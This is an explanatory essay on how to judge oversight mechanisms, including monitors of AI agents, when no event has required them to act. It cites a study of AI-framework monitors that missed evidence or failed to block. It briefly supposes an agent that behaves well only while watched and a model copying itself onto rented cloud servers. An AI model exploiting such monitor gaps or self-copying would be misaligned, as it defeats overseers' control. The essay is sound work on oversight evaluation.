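# Activation opportunities: how to judge an oversight mechanism that no event has yet required

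## What an activation opportunity is, and what a record without one can show

An oversight mechanism is a person, rule, body or program meant to notice or stop a system's harmful behaviour. For AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as paying invoices with little human direction, it might be a human who approves certain actions, a monitor that scans the agent's activity, or someone with the authority to shut the agent down. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for such oversight, partly in response. Many mechanisms are meant for events that rarely happen, so a whole evaluation can pass without one. The evaluator then has a clean record, which is easy to misread in two opposite ways.

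In an invented case, two teams each run an AI agent that makes 20,000 supplier payments a year. One familiar fraud is a message that seems to come from a supplier and asks for future payments to go to a new bank account. Team A has a human reviewer who checks every change to a supplier's bank details before it takes effect. Team B has no reviewer. Over the year, neither team receives a fraudulent change request or loses money, and Team A's reviewer approves 60 changes, all genuine.

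Nobody attempted the fraud at either team that year, so the year tested neither A's reviewer nor B's lack of one. A manager at A who wants to save a salary might overlook this and argue that B had no reviewer and came to no harm. A colleague might make the same mistake by replying that the reviewer clearly works, having checked 60 changes and let no fraud through.

### The terms

An activation condition is the written test an evaluator uses to decide whether an event required the mechanism to act. For A's reviewer, the condition could be that someone other than the supplier asked to change the supplier's bank details. An event that meets the condition is an activation opportunity, whether or not the mechanism acted. Engineers call it a demand. A missed opportunity is one where the mechanism acts too late or not at all. A false activation is an action by the mechanism that no event required.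 Exposure is the amount of operation the evaluator observed, in hours, transactions or runs.

Team A's year therefore has an exposure of 20,000 payments, 60 reviews and no activation opportunities. The reviews don't count as activation opportunities because, for this reviewer, "to act" means to hold or reject a change, and a genuine change calls for neither. The figure of 60 misleads people because the reviewer did something each time. The verdict for such a mechanism is "not exercised", which is neither a pass nor a fail.

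Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly. They define control as operational, working before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works through detection, repair or incentives. They call the two together "supervision" and list the human in the loop under control. By these definitions, A's reviewer is a control, and an accountant who went through the year's payments in January would be oversight. The classification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In their factory example, an automated production line and its human quality inspector can count as two systems, with the inspector overseeing the line, or as one system with a human in the loop.

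A missing event causes the same problem on either side of that line, so "oversight mechanism" covers both. The deadlines differ, however. Banks, for example, catch some fraud as it happens and some only later, in time to reverse the transaction. Catching a problem the following morning would count as a missed opportunity for A's reviewer but might be a perfectly good result for the accountant.

### Four combinations

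Sorting events by whether they required the mechanism and whether the mechanism acted gives four cells for the payment example.

| | The reviewer rejected or held the change | The reviewer approved the change |
|---|---|---|
| The change was fraudulent | Fraud stopped. Team A: 0 | Missed opportunity. Team A: 0 |
| The change was genuine | False activation. Team A: 0 | Correct approval. Team A: 60 |

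Everything A knows about its reviewer is in the bottom right-hand cell. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, which means telling cases that need action from cases that do not. Measuring performance on such a task requires both rows. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers that can reject recommendations, computes a hit rate (the share of errors that the overseer rejects) and a false-alarm rate (the share of correct recommendations that it wrongly rejects). Its worked figures are a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. One overseer could have both rates, and anyone who saw only the hit rate would think it excellent.

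A's reviewer has the opposite gap. The false-alarm rate is 0 out of 60, but the hit rate is undefined because it is 0 out of 0.

Statistical software may still supply a number. Signal detection researchers summarise the two rates as a sensitivity, d′, which is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. Because a rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z-score, they often correct the rates first. *Beyond Accuracy* uses the standard log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total. The correction is harmless when both rows contain plenty of cases. Reviewer A never saw a fraud, but the correction turns A's 0 out of 0 into a hit rate of 0.5, and 0 out of 60 into a false-alarm rate of about 0.008. The resulting d′ is roughly 2.4, which would normally be a respectable score.

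The 60 approvals are some evidence that the reviewer does not obstruct genuine suppliers. But a reviewer who clicked "approve" without reading anything would have left the same 60 entries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends naming the claimed oversight function, building a trace that could disprove the claim, and deciding beforehand which observation would count as control. No number of genuine changes can disprove the claim that A's reviewer stops fraud.

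### Whether it works and whether anyone needs it

The reviewer works if they would stop a fraudulent change. The usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the mechanism fails when an event requires it. Whether team A needs the reviewer is a separate question that depends on how often people attempt fraud, what a successful fraud costs, and what other safeguards exist, such as a bank that compares the account holder's name with the payee's. An excellent reviewer adds little if the bank already catches every false account, while a team under constant attack may badly need a reviewer even if its current one misses every fraudulent change.

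Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. This seems right as a statement of what oversight is for. But using it to judge a single year without fraud conflates the two questions, because even an excellent reviewer prevents no loss in such a year.

Gaube and colleagues' list of preconditions is more useful to team A. The overseer must have the right information, notice the relevant cues, interpret them correctly, be able to intervene, and have an intervention that is feasible in the situation. An evaluator can check some of this without a fraud attempt, such as whether the reviewer sees the old account next to the new one, and whether a rejection blocks the payment or the agent can pay by another route. A failed check is enough to show that the mechanism does not work as it stands. Passing every check does not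 show that it works, because a reviewer with the right screen and full authority may still not notice a forged letterhead. They also warn that merely having overseers does not guarantee any reduction in risk and may create an illusion of control.

### Why the evidence has no weight

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. An evaluator updates by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio.

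Let *n* be the number of activation opportunities in the year, *f* the reviewer's probability of failure on demand, and *h* the probability that a fraudulent change ends in a loss if no reviewer stops it. Suppose that this fraud is the only source of loss and that attempts are independent of one another. Then

- with a reviewer, P(no loss) = (1 − *fh*)ⁿ
- without a reviewer, P(no loss) = (1 − *h*)ⁿ

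When *n* is 0 both expressions equal 1, for every value of *f* and *h*.

Compare two hypotheses about team B. Under the first, a reviewer would be vital, because an unreviewed fraud leads to a loss 90% of the time (*h* = 0.9). Under the second, a reviewer would be useless, because something else always stops the fraud (*h* = 0). With no fraudulent requests, "no loss" has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and an evaluator who began the year at even odds should end it at even odds. The exposure does not appear in the formula, so two million payments with no fraudulent requests would not distinguish the hypotheses any better than 20,000.

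A single fraudulent request would have changed this. If one had reached B and caused no loss, that result would have had probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, a ratio of ten to one in favour of doing without a reviewer.

The same arithmetic applies to the colleague who credits A's reviewer. With *h* still at 0.9, the probability of no loss after one attempted fraud is 0.955 for a good reviewer, who fails on 5% of frauds, and 0.1 for one who fails on all of them. One attempt without a loss therefore favors the good reviewer by nearly ten to one. With no attempts, the probability of no loss is 1 for both, so anyone who accepts the argument against the manager has to accept it against the colleague too.

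The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses a related failure, the observation selection effect, using fishing as an example. In the usual telling, a net with a wide mesh lets every short fish escape. The catch therefore consists of long fish whatever lives in the lake, and is no evidence for "all the fish here are long" over "half of them are". Sober notes that a definition of strength of evidence based on the likelihood ratio would have to change if another measure were used. That matters less here, because evidence that is equally probable under a hypothesis and its negation leaves the hypothesis's probability unchanged, and the standard Bayesian measures all count that as no support.

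A year without fraudulent requests is evidence about how often fraud occurs. Such a year is more probable if fraud is rare than if it is common, so both teams in the payment example can infer an upper limit on its frequency. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* uses the same reasoning against Warren's wartime argument that the lack of sabotage confirmed the existence of a Japanese-American fifth column, a hidden body of saboteurs. Such a group might hold back for a while, but "no sabotage" is still more probable if there are no saboteurs, so it is evidence against the group's existence. The year without fraudulent requests is not evidence about the reviewer's skill, however, as long as that skill doesn't affect whether such requests arrive.

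That last condition can fail. Fraudsters may know that A has a sharp reviewer and go elsewhere. A quiet year would then be somewhat more probable with a good reviewer than with a bad one, so the ratio would not be exactly 1. An AI agent that behaves well because it expects a monitor to catch it would be a similar case. Deterrence is a real benefit, but anyone who claims it needs evidence about what the fraudsters knew. B had an equally quiet year without a reviewer, which is a slight reason to doubt that deterrence explains A's.

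The outcome record alone cannot show that a mechanism is unnecessary, though other grounds may. Manheim and Homewood, for instance, accept that an AI text-adventure game arguably needs no oversight because its use adds so little risk.

### A pass over an empty set

"Every fraudulent change was rejected" is vacuously true of team A's year, because there were no fraudulent changes to reject. An automated evaluation can report a pass for the same reason. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a quality gate, a set of checks that must pass before a company releases software. On one run the gate passed in 48 seconds, although one part of it had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. Someone had failed to initialise a database, so the cases that depended on it raised errors. The gate excluded those cases and counted violations only among cases that had produced a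 result. When no cases were left, the count was zero, which the gate treated as a pass. This continued for about two weeks.

The repaired gate compares the number of cases that ran with the number that should have run, and has a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next build failed on the same six of eight. Jeon describes the old gate as "a two-symbol alphabet asked to carry three states". The account comes from a single author and outsiders cannot inspect the system, but anyone can reproduce the central logical fault with an empty list.

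"Not exercised" serves the same purpose for an oversight mechanism as "unable to determine", with two differences. Jeon's missing checks never ran, whereas A's reviewer worked all year but had nothing to stop. Also, "unable to determine" fails the build automatically, while "not exercised" lets the evaluator decide what to do next. The evaluator may use an inserted event, which is an event created to give the mechanism something to act on. Engineers run a similar check, called a proof test, on a schedule for equipment that sits idle between demands.

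### Designed, invoked, exercised

Ruan (2026) had to choose a rule for scoring a mechanism that exists but has never had to do anything. *Governance by Design* assesses OpenClaw, a large collection of AI agents that independent users run and that deal with one another over the internet, against 64 yes-or-no items. The items come from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's account of what a society needs. There are four for each of sixteen institutions, covering its infrastructure, its working mechanisms, its coordination with the other institutions and its grounding in shared norms.

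To count as present, an item needs a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, a history of invocation, and a purpose specific to governance. Ruan divides the history requirement into two tiers. A mechanism is "designed and specified" if it has been formally specified and resourced, even if nothing has triggered it yet, and it has "documented invocation" if an event has triggered it. Only a mechanism with documented invocation counts as present, because, Ruan argues, existence without activation is no evidence that a mechanism operates. OpenClaw's handling of security flaws qualifies because there are public advisories about particular flaws. Of the sixteen institutions, nine have infrastructure and three have working mechanisms.

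Ruan acknowledges that the rule favours reactive governance and would give too low a score to a community that had carefully built safeguards but not yet needed them. The paper recommends that later assessments report the tiers separately, and its own scoring shows why. MoltDAO, a system in which humans and agents vote on proposals, still gets a mark for infrastructure without any documented invocation, which is hard to reconcile with the stated requirement that an item meet all three criteria. The mark seems reasonable, but a single yes or no has to cover both whether a mechanism exists and whether it has been used.

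Which scoring mistake is worse depends on what the score is for. Ruan defends conservative scoring because the aim is to find gaps in governance, and understating what exists is the safer error for that aim. Understating is the worse error for a manager deciding whether to abolish A's reviewer, because if an untriggered safeguard scores as absent, abolishing it appears to lose nothing.

A documented invocation is not necessarily an activation opportunity. Sixty change requests triggered A's reviewer, and each was an actual event with a log entry, so the reviewer passes on a plain reading of the rule. But none of the 60 warranted a rejection. Auditors face a similar problem when they separate a control's design from its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked as designed over a period. The 60 completed reviews are good evidence that somebody followed the procedure, but they don't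 show whether the procedure catches a forged request. An evaluator of team A should therefore record three facts instead of the two in Ruan's tiers: a review procedure in place, 60 invocations, and no activation opportunities.

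## Writing down the event that would require the mechanism

The claim that team A had no activation opportunities that year depends on what counts as one. If every change request counts, A had 60. If only the requests that the reviewer found suspicious count, A had none, and would still have had none if ten frauds had gone through unnoticed. So the evaluator has to write down the activation condition, preferably before anyone looks at the record.

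### Working back from the harm

The easiest way to find the event is to work backwards from the harm. At team A, the harm is money in a fraudster's account. Just before that, the agent pays a genuine invoice using false bank details. Earlier, the false details take effect, and before that the change request waits for the reviewer. The reviewer has no authority over payments, so the review of the request is the last point at which this mechanism could prevent the loss. The false request is therefore the event that requires the reviewer, even if the payment follows weeks later.

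Process engineers define a demand similarly. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) note that the process industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, does not formally define "demand". They read it as a predefined state or event that requires the safety function to respond. Their example is a drum that collects waste gas on its way to a flare. The hazardous event is that the drum's outlet stays shut when it should open. The demand is the pressure reaching a set point, which they assume happens two to five times a year, and the required response is to open an emergency valve.

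If the valve fails, a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. That device is needed only when the valve has already failed, so if it has gone a long time without opening, that may just mean that the valve works. The same applies to Team A's bank if it compares account names, because a fraud that the reviewer stops never reaches the bank. Each mechanism therefore needs its own condition, even when they all guard against the same harm.

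### The form

The first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), since replaced, required designers to write down the assumed sources of demand and their rate, the trip point, the response time, the criteria for successful operation and the highest allowable rate of spurious trips, among many other things. Six entries are enough for an evaluator of an oversight mechanism.

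| Entry | What to write | Team A's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happens, described without mentioning the mechanism | A request to change a supplier's bank details that the supplier did not make |
| Threshold | How far the event must go before it counts | The request reaches team A. One is enough, whatever the sum at stake |
| Scope | Which systems, period and cases are in or out | All suppliers the agent pays, for the year. Requests from a supplier's hijacked mailbox are in, and so are changes the agent makes up. A supplier's own typing errors are out |
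| Required response | What the mechanism must do | Hold or reject the change, so that the old details stay in force |
| Time limit | The latest moment at which the response still prevents the harm | Before the new details take effect |
| Independent detection | How the evaluator will learn of the event if the mechanism misses it | The supplier's own answer, which someone other than the reviewer obtains through contact details already on file |

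A request counts once it reaches team A, whether or not it enters the reviewer's queue. Counting only queued requests would miss a false request that bypassed the queue and took effect, which is the sort of failure the evaluator wants to find.

The evaluator should include in the required response everything that has to work. For alarms, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out as one function, and credits the low-integrity version with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's click on "reject" counts only if it keeps the old details in force.

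The time limit should run from the moment the mechanism can first respond. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) explains the "process safety time", which runs from a failure in the plant or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The current IEC 61511, as read out in a podcast by the safety consultancy Kenexis, requires designers to give each function a response time that fits within this period. But the function has less time than that, because it can't respond until the event crosses its threshold. An article in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) therefore counts the time available from the set point. A's reviewer has a generous limit because the change waits for approval. A monitor that only sends alerts doesn't pause the agent, so if the agent can delete a database in a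 minute, an alert that someone reads after five minutes is a missed opportunity.

Evaluators are probably most tempted to leave the independent detection entry blank. It matters because of shared causes, a concern of IEC's. If a control system and the protection behind it use similar equipment, one fault can create the demand and disable the response at the same moment. Suppose A's reviewer checks each request by ringing the number printed on it. If the request is fraudulent, the fraudster answers and confirms the change, and the reviewer approves it. An evaluator who later rings the same number will count the change as genuine, so the record won't show the missed opportunity.

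*Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the chemical industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), counts a valid signal to a mechanical shutdown system as a demand "whether or not the device actually responds". This sensible rule includes both successes and failures. The guide also explicitly excludes shutdown systems that only protect equipment and have no bearing on leaks. One weakness is that a dead sensor sends no signal, so the demand goes uncounted. Elsewhere the guide avoids this problem by counting a relief valve that fails to open when conditions in the system reach the trigger point. An evaluator should prefer this kind of wording, which defines a demand by the system's conditions rather than by a signal.

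### How often the event comes

The expected rate of demands affects what an evaluator should count and how surprising an empty record is. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes the three modes of operation in IEC 61508, a broader safety standard. The table adds examples of oversight that are not from Intertek.

| Mode | Demands | Engineering example | Oversight example | Usual measure |
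|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand | At most one a year | Smoke alarm in a home | Authority to shut an agent down | Probability of failure on demand |
| High demand | More than one a year | The flare drum's emergency valve | Approval of irreversible actions, where bad requests are common | Dangerous failures per hour, or failure on demand |
| Continuous | No separate demands | Fly-by-wire controls in an aircraft | Standing limits on an agent's access | Dangerous failures per hour |

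The mode depends on how often the event occurs, however busy the mechanism is. Intertek points out that a smoke alarm senses the air all the time, though a household may never have a fire. The 60 reviews by A's reviewer are like the alarm sampling clean air. If false requests reach A less than once a year, the reviewer is a low-demand mechanism with a steady workload. Someone who approves a coding agent's requests to delete files may see a bad one every week, which would make that job high-demand.

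Under IEC's 2003 definition, a function operates in continuous mode if its dangerous failure would lead to a potential hazard without any further failure, unless someone acts to prevent it. In demand mode, a hazard arises only if something else also goes wrong. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces IEC's explanation, gives anti-lock brakes as an example of demand mode and a machine's speed control as an example of continuous mode.

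Suppose a payment agent draws on whichever account has funds, and an access limit keeps it away from the payroll account. If the limit lapses overnight, the agent may spend the wages the next morning in its normal work. The limit has to hold all the time, not just when a particular event occurs, so there are no separate opportunities from which to calculate a success rate. The evaluator can instead compare the agent's actual permissions with the written limit hour by hour and count every lapse, including those the agent never used. Whether the limit operates continuously or on demand can depend on the agent. If this agent would touch the payroll account only after a fraudster had tricked it, the limit operates on demand, and each such attempt is an activation opportunity.

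Engineers disagree about using one demand a year as the limit for low demand. Brown, writing under the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, gives a second criterion for low demand, that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests. The reasoning is that a periodic test helps only if it has a good chance of finding a hidden fault before the next demand occurs. Lundteigen and colleagues call that criterion outdated. Kenexis, in another podcast episode, calls the one-year limit technically wrong and argues that test frequency should decide the mode.

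For an AI agent, it seems more useful to compare the expected rate of demands with the length of the evaluation. If demands come at random, once a year on average, about 37% of years contain none, so an empty year is unsurprising. If the evaluator expected one a week, an empty year suggests that the expectation or the condition is wrong, or that nobody is detecting the events. This is a good reason to follow IEC's requirement and write the assumed rate next to the condition, even if the entry has to be "unknown".

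High-demand mechanisms have an advantage because ordinary operation keeps testing them. In the flare case, which uses hypothetical failure rates, Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that a valve facing 20 demands a year would need about 36 proof tests a year to meet its target for failure on demand, and about 359 if the target were ten times stricter. They consider testing that often unrealistic and suggest giving credit for successful responses to real demands. A shutdown authority that nobody has had to use has no such responses to credit.

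### Asking whether a capability applies before asking whether it is necessary

Governments face a larger version of this problem when they prepare for AI emergencies that have not happened. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to identify the capabilities a state needs without first predicting which crisis will come.

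The paper defines a capability as a function paired with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means that a government can cut off a deployed AI system. The paper then sets out scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. Each class has three axes with two options each. For cyber threats, the axes are whether someone intends the outcome, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or diffuse, and whether the AI acts autonomously or a human must approve the decisive step. The aim is a scenario for each of the eight combinations in a class, which would make 32 in total, but the paper gives 28 in one place and 29 in another.

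The paper uses the axes so that its scenarios aren't limited to those its authors already worry about. It cites a set of 15 American planning scenarios that skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism because 12 of them involved it. Someone still has to choose the axes, so they don't remove this kind of bias, but they make it visible.

For each pair of scenario and capability, a rater first asks whether the capability is applicable, meaning that it responds to a need the scenario creates. If not, the rater leaves every other entry blank. Otherwise, the rater next asks whether the capability is necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it and no realistic substitute exists. The remaining ratings cover how effective the capability is, what harm its use would cause, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time.

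The blanks are the part most worth copying. Someone who started by asking "was it necessary?" would answer "no" both for a capability that had a good substitute and for one that the scenario never called on. Team A's manager made this mistake about the reviewer. For an oversight mechanism, the first question is whether any event met the activation condition. The same order of questions applies to trials that deliberately remove a mechanism.

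The authors acknowledge that their results are thin. They list 65 capabilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, and members of the research team did the rating themselves. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 at once, from which the authors infer that a government missing any one of them might have no working response. The capability was needed but had to be prepared in advance in about 62% of the loss-of-control cells and 57% of the power-concentration cells, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Most of the rules the authors tried for setting priorities gave nearly the same order, with coordination at the top. When they counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios and containing deployed systems rose to 32%.

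One scenario in the power-concentration class, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capability. Mengesha and colleagues infer either that their list has a gap or that the problem is not one of acute response. A gap is plausible, since they had not rated 52 of the 65 capabilities and describe their counts as lower bounds. Their definition of "necessary" also allows a third explanation. If either of two capabilities would be enough, neither is indispensable, but a government would still need one of them.

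Their second explanation, that some harms build up without any moment at which a mechanism should have acted, may apply when an evaluator makes an honest attempt to fill in the form and still can't name the event. In that case it is better to measure the condition of the system over time, as with a continuous function, than to invent an event to count.

The appendix gives a procedure for finding when a response would count. The rater divides a scenario into successive moments and finds the first that passes three tests: the need exists, a well-meaning government that had the capability would know and agree that it should act, and the action can still reach its target. The rater finds the last useful moment by working back from the harm. A response counts if it falls between these two moments.

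However, the second test is risky to use in an activation condition. A forgery good enough to fool any careful reviewer would fail the test, even though the supplier did not make the request and the money is still at risk. It seems better to count the forgery as a missed opportunity and note that nobody could reasonably have spotted it. Otherwise, the evaluator would decide which frauds were detectable after seeing which ones the reviewer missed.

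Mengesha and colleagues say that their method does not specify triggers, so their scenarios are not yet activation conditions. One describes an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. To turn this into a condition for a shutdown authority, someone would have to decide whether an attempted copy counts or only a running one, how quickly the authority must shut it down, and whose records would reveal the copy if the developer's own monitor missed it.

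### Conditions that go wrong

A condition defined by the mechanism's own alarm can never reveal a missed opportunity. If A's evaluator counts only requests that the reviewer flagged, the number of opportunities always equals the number of activations, and the reviewer has a perfect score from the first flag onwards. If the reviewer flags nothing, the evaluator counts no opportunities and therefore no failures. An evaluator can catch this problem by trying to describe a record in which the mechanism fails. If the condition's wording makes such a record impossible, the condition is useless for judging the mechanism.

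A condition can also be so broad that routine work meets it. Under the condition "any change to a supplier's bank details", team A's 60 genuine changes would all count as opportunities, with no sensible way to score them. The signs of an overly broad condition are that the number of opportunities rises with the volume of work and that most of the events should be let through.

For some mechanisms, though, routine work is the right thing to count. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for assessing companies' AI agents, gives the example of a finance agent asked to pay a supplier $75,000 when policy requires extra approval above $50,000. The agent should hold the payment until it has that approval. The mechanism under test is the gate that makes the agent wait, so every large payment without approval requires the gate to act, whether or not the supplier is honest. Team A also has a gate, the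 rule that no change takes effect before review. That rule had 60 opportunities in the year when the reviewer had none, so an evaluator who treats the two as one mechanism will credit the reviewer with the gate's record.

Conditions are often too narrow because they include details of the last fraud anyone remembers. One check is to vary the false request along the three axes from the crisis study. It might come from a lookalike address or the supplier's real mailbox, with or without help from inside team A, and for a large or a small supplier. "A request from a lookalike address" covers only four of those eight cases, while "a request the supplier did not make" covers them all. A condition that requires money to have reached the fraudster is worse, because it excludes every fraud the reviewer stops. In the extreme case, no event can meet the condition, and the evaluator can discover this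 by trying to write a realistic test event.

The last fault is a condition written after the results are in. Suppose that in a later year A's reviewer approves a fraudulent change sent from a supplier's hijacked mailbox, and the evaluator then decides that hijacked mailboxes were never the reviewer's job. That may be a reasonable view of the job, but adopting it after the approval removes a missed opportunity from that year's record. The usual signs are a condition with no date or an exclusion that fits one awkward case. Evaluators do sometimes discover that a condition was badly drafted. They can then change it, provided they keep the dated original, explain the change and give the count under both versions.

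## Checking the record for such events

Once the activation condition has a date on it, the evaluator can search the record for events that met it. The mechanism's log is an obvious place to start, but it contains only what the mechanism detected.

### Searching and sorting

The evaluator first determines the exposure and notes any gaps in it. If team A's agent had spent a week on a backup server that kept no logs, the exposure would be 51 weeks instead of 52.

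The search then needs a source that doesn't depend on the mechanism. For A's reviewer, a good one is the change history that the payment software keeps for each supplier's bank details. Comparing only January's details with December's could miss a fraudster's account that was added and removed in between. The history lists 60 changes and the review log lists the same 60, so no change bypassed the reviewer. Someone then makes the independent check named in the condition, and the suppliers confirm all 60.

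To find requests that never became changes, the evaluator also searches the shared mailbox and the mail filter's quarantine. The evaluator reads suppliers' complaints too, since a supplier whose money went elsewhere will eventually chase an invoice that A thinks it has paid. None of these checks turns up a false request, so the evaluator now has evidence for the count of zero, which was previously an assumption.

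Some records are too large to read in full. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) explains that American federal agencies estimate their improper payments by auditing a sample of the previous year's payments. Sampling works for common errors, but if one of A's 20,000 payments had been diverted, a random sample of 200 would have only a 1% chance of including it. For rare events, it is better to find where the event must leave a trace and read everything there, which at team A means reading 60 changes.

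The evaluator sorts whatever the search finds into four groups.

| Group | Example at team A | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on | The reviewer holds a forged request | A success for the reviewer |
| Missed | The reviewer approves a forged request, holds it too late or never receives it | A failure |
| Stopped earlier by something else | A clerk spots the forgery and deletes it before it enters the queue | Towards the frequency of fraud only |
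| Undeterminable | The supplier has closed down and nobody can confirm the request | Separately, as a range |

A forgery that the clerk deleted still reached team A, so it meets the condition as written. But the reviewer had no chance to respond, so counting it as a success or a failure would be unfair. The forgery does help show how often the fraud occurs.

Evaluators should report the miss rate as a range that accounts for undeterminable cases, rather than drop those cases. Suppose the reviewer receives four forged requests in a later year, holds three and approves one. The reviewer also approves a change for a supplier that has since closed down, so evaluators can't determine whether that request was genuine. The miss rate is one in four (25%) if it was genuine and two in five (40%) if it was forged.

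Team A's search found nothing because nobody had attempted the fraud. A log can also show no events when the monitor never receives them, another safeguard handles them first, the mechanism deters them, or nobody has looked for them.

### The monitor does not receive the events

Software that monitors an AI agent usually reads a structured record of the agent's activity, such as a message or a tool call (the agent's request to use another program). If the relevant part is somewhere the monitor doesn't read, the monitor can run normally and still miss it. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 such cases in public software frameworks for AI applications.

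In one case, a detector in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for filtering what a model produces, reported a match for a forbidden pattern, but nothing connected that result to the decision to block, so the text went through. An evaluator who counted blocked outputs would have found none and might have concluded that the pattern never came up. Comparing the detector's results with the list of blocks would have exposed the fault. That comparison wouldn't help in other cases, where a monitor read text messages but never received images or a newer type of request.

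Liao groups the faults by the first step that failed. In five cases, the evidence was in a part of the record that the monitor didn't read, and in another five, a positive result didn't trigger the intended action. In four, the monitor relied on the wrong one of two conflicting sources. The last four involved new kinds of input that the monitor did not yet cover.

To confirm a case, Liao sent the same known marker, such as the name of a prohibited tool or a made-up credential, through two versions of the software, one from just before a public repair and one from just after. Liao placed the marker only in the part of the record that the repair affected, because both versions might have caught it elsewhere. A case counted if the older version was meant to have a safeguard there, ran normally and missed the marker, while the repaired version caught it. Liao separately checked whether the monitor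 could see the marker and whether the right action followed. In a comparison of five cases, ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault.

Two scales grade the evidence. The first concerns the reproduction:

- Tier A (17 cases): Liao ran the monitor code within the framework or one of its modules.
- Tier B (one case): Liao isolated the changed logic and used stand-ins for unrelated parts.

The second concerns how far the failure reached:

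- E1 (14 cases): it affected enforcement, such as blocking an output or interrupting an agent.
- E2 (three cases): it removed evidence from the input to a verifier or a safety prompt.
- E3 (one case): it hid evidence only from a channel used for observation.

Even an E1 case shows only that a marker got past a safeguard in a test, not that harmful content got past it in use. One of the 14 also relied on an artificial component to receive the monitor's result.

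Liao says the 18 cases don't show how common such failures are. They were chosen partly because they were easy to reproduce, and only faults that had been repaired could be included. A random batch of 55 merged code changes produced no confirmed case. A later search of 300 recent change requests, under a rule fixed in advance, produced one, and attempts to reproduce three more were unfinished. The 18 cases also don't show that any monitor once worked and then stopped, because Liao tested only the faulty version and its repair. Some of these monitors may have been unable to detect the events from the time they were installed.

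An evaluator can catch some of these faults by comparing the number of actions the agent took with the number the monitor examined. Equal totals don't rule out every fault, because an action may reach the monitor with the important field empty. To find that kind of fault, the evaluator needs to insert a simple event as a known marker. The evaluator should also note the dates of any framework updates during the period, since a monitor that received the events before an update may not have received them afterward.

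### Another safeguard absorbs the event

The Therac-20 was a radiation therapy machine with a computer added to hardware that could work without it. Independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented treatment if the machine was set up wrongly. Its successor, the Therac-25, relied more on software for this protection, and the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed these accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

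In two of the accidents, both fatal and both at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the software mishandled a correction. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. If an operator made such an edit fast enough, one part of the program set up the machine from the old entry and another part from the new one.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class arrived, then might not do so again for months. After hearing about Tyler, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented and found that some of the students' unusual editing sequences triggered the fault. The protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner explain that nobody had recognised the problem earlier because the interlocks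 had prevented any injuries.

Each of those shutdowns was an activation opportunity in which the hardware protection acted. But anyone searching for injured patients would have found none, and could have concluded that the software was sound or that the protection had never been needed. The evidence was the blown fuses, which looked like a maintenance problem.

Leveson and Turner say that AECL took advantage of the computer's ability to control and monitor the hardware, and that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware backups weren't worth the expense. They don't claim that AECL dropped the interlocks because of the Therac-20's clean record. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't even know that the Therac-25 used some of the Therac-20's software.

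AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 relied on past operation. It left out any remaining software errors, on the grounds that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It also put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification. Field experience on machines with interlocks could not have shown what a software error would do to a patient on a machine without them.

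An evaluator should therefore list all the other safeguards that could stop the event and search their records too, including fault reports and maintenance tickets. How to read the results depends on whether a safeguard acts before or after the reviewer. If team A's mail filter blocks a forged request, the request never reaches the reviewer. But if A's bank rejects a payment because the account holder's name is wrong, the false details have already got past the reviewer, so the case counts as an opportunity the reviewer missed.

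Some backups leave less of a trace than a blown fuse. Leveson noted in *The Therac-25*, thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. If one fault disables both the system and its backup, the evaluator will find no shutdown in the record.

### The mechanism deters the event

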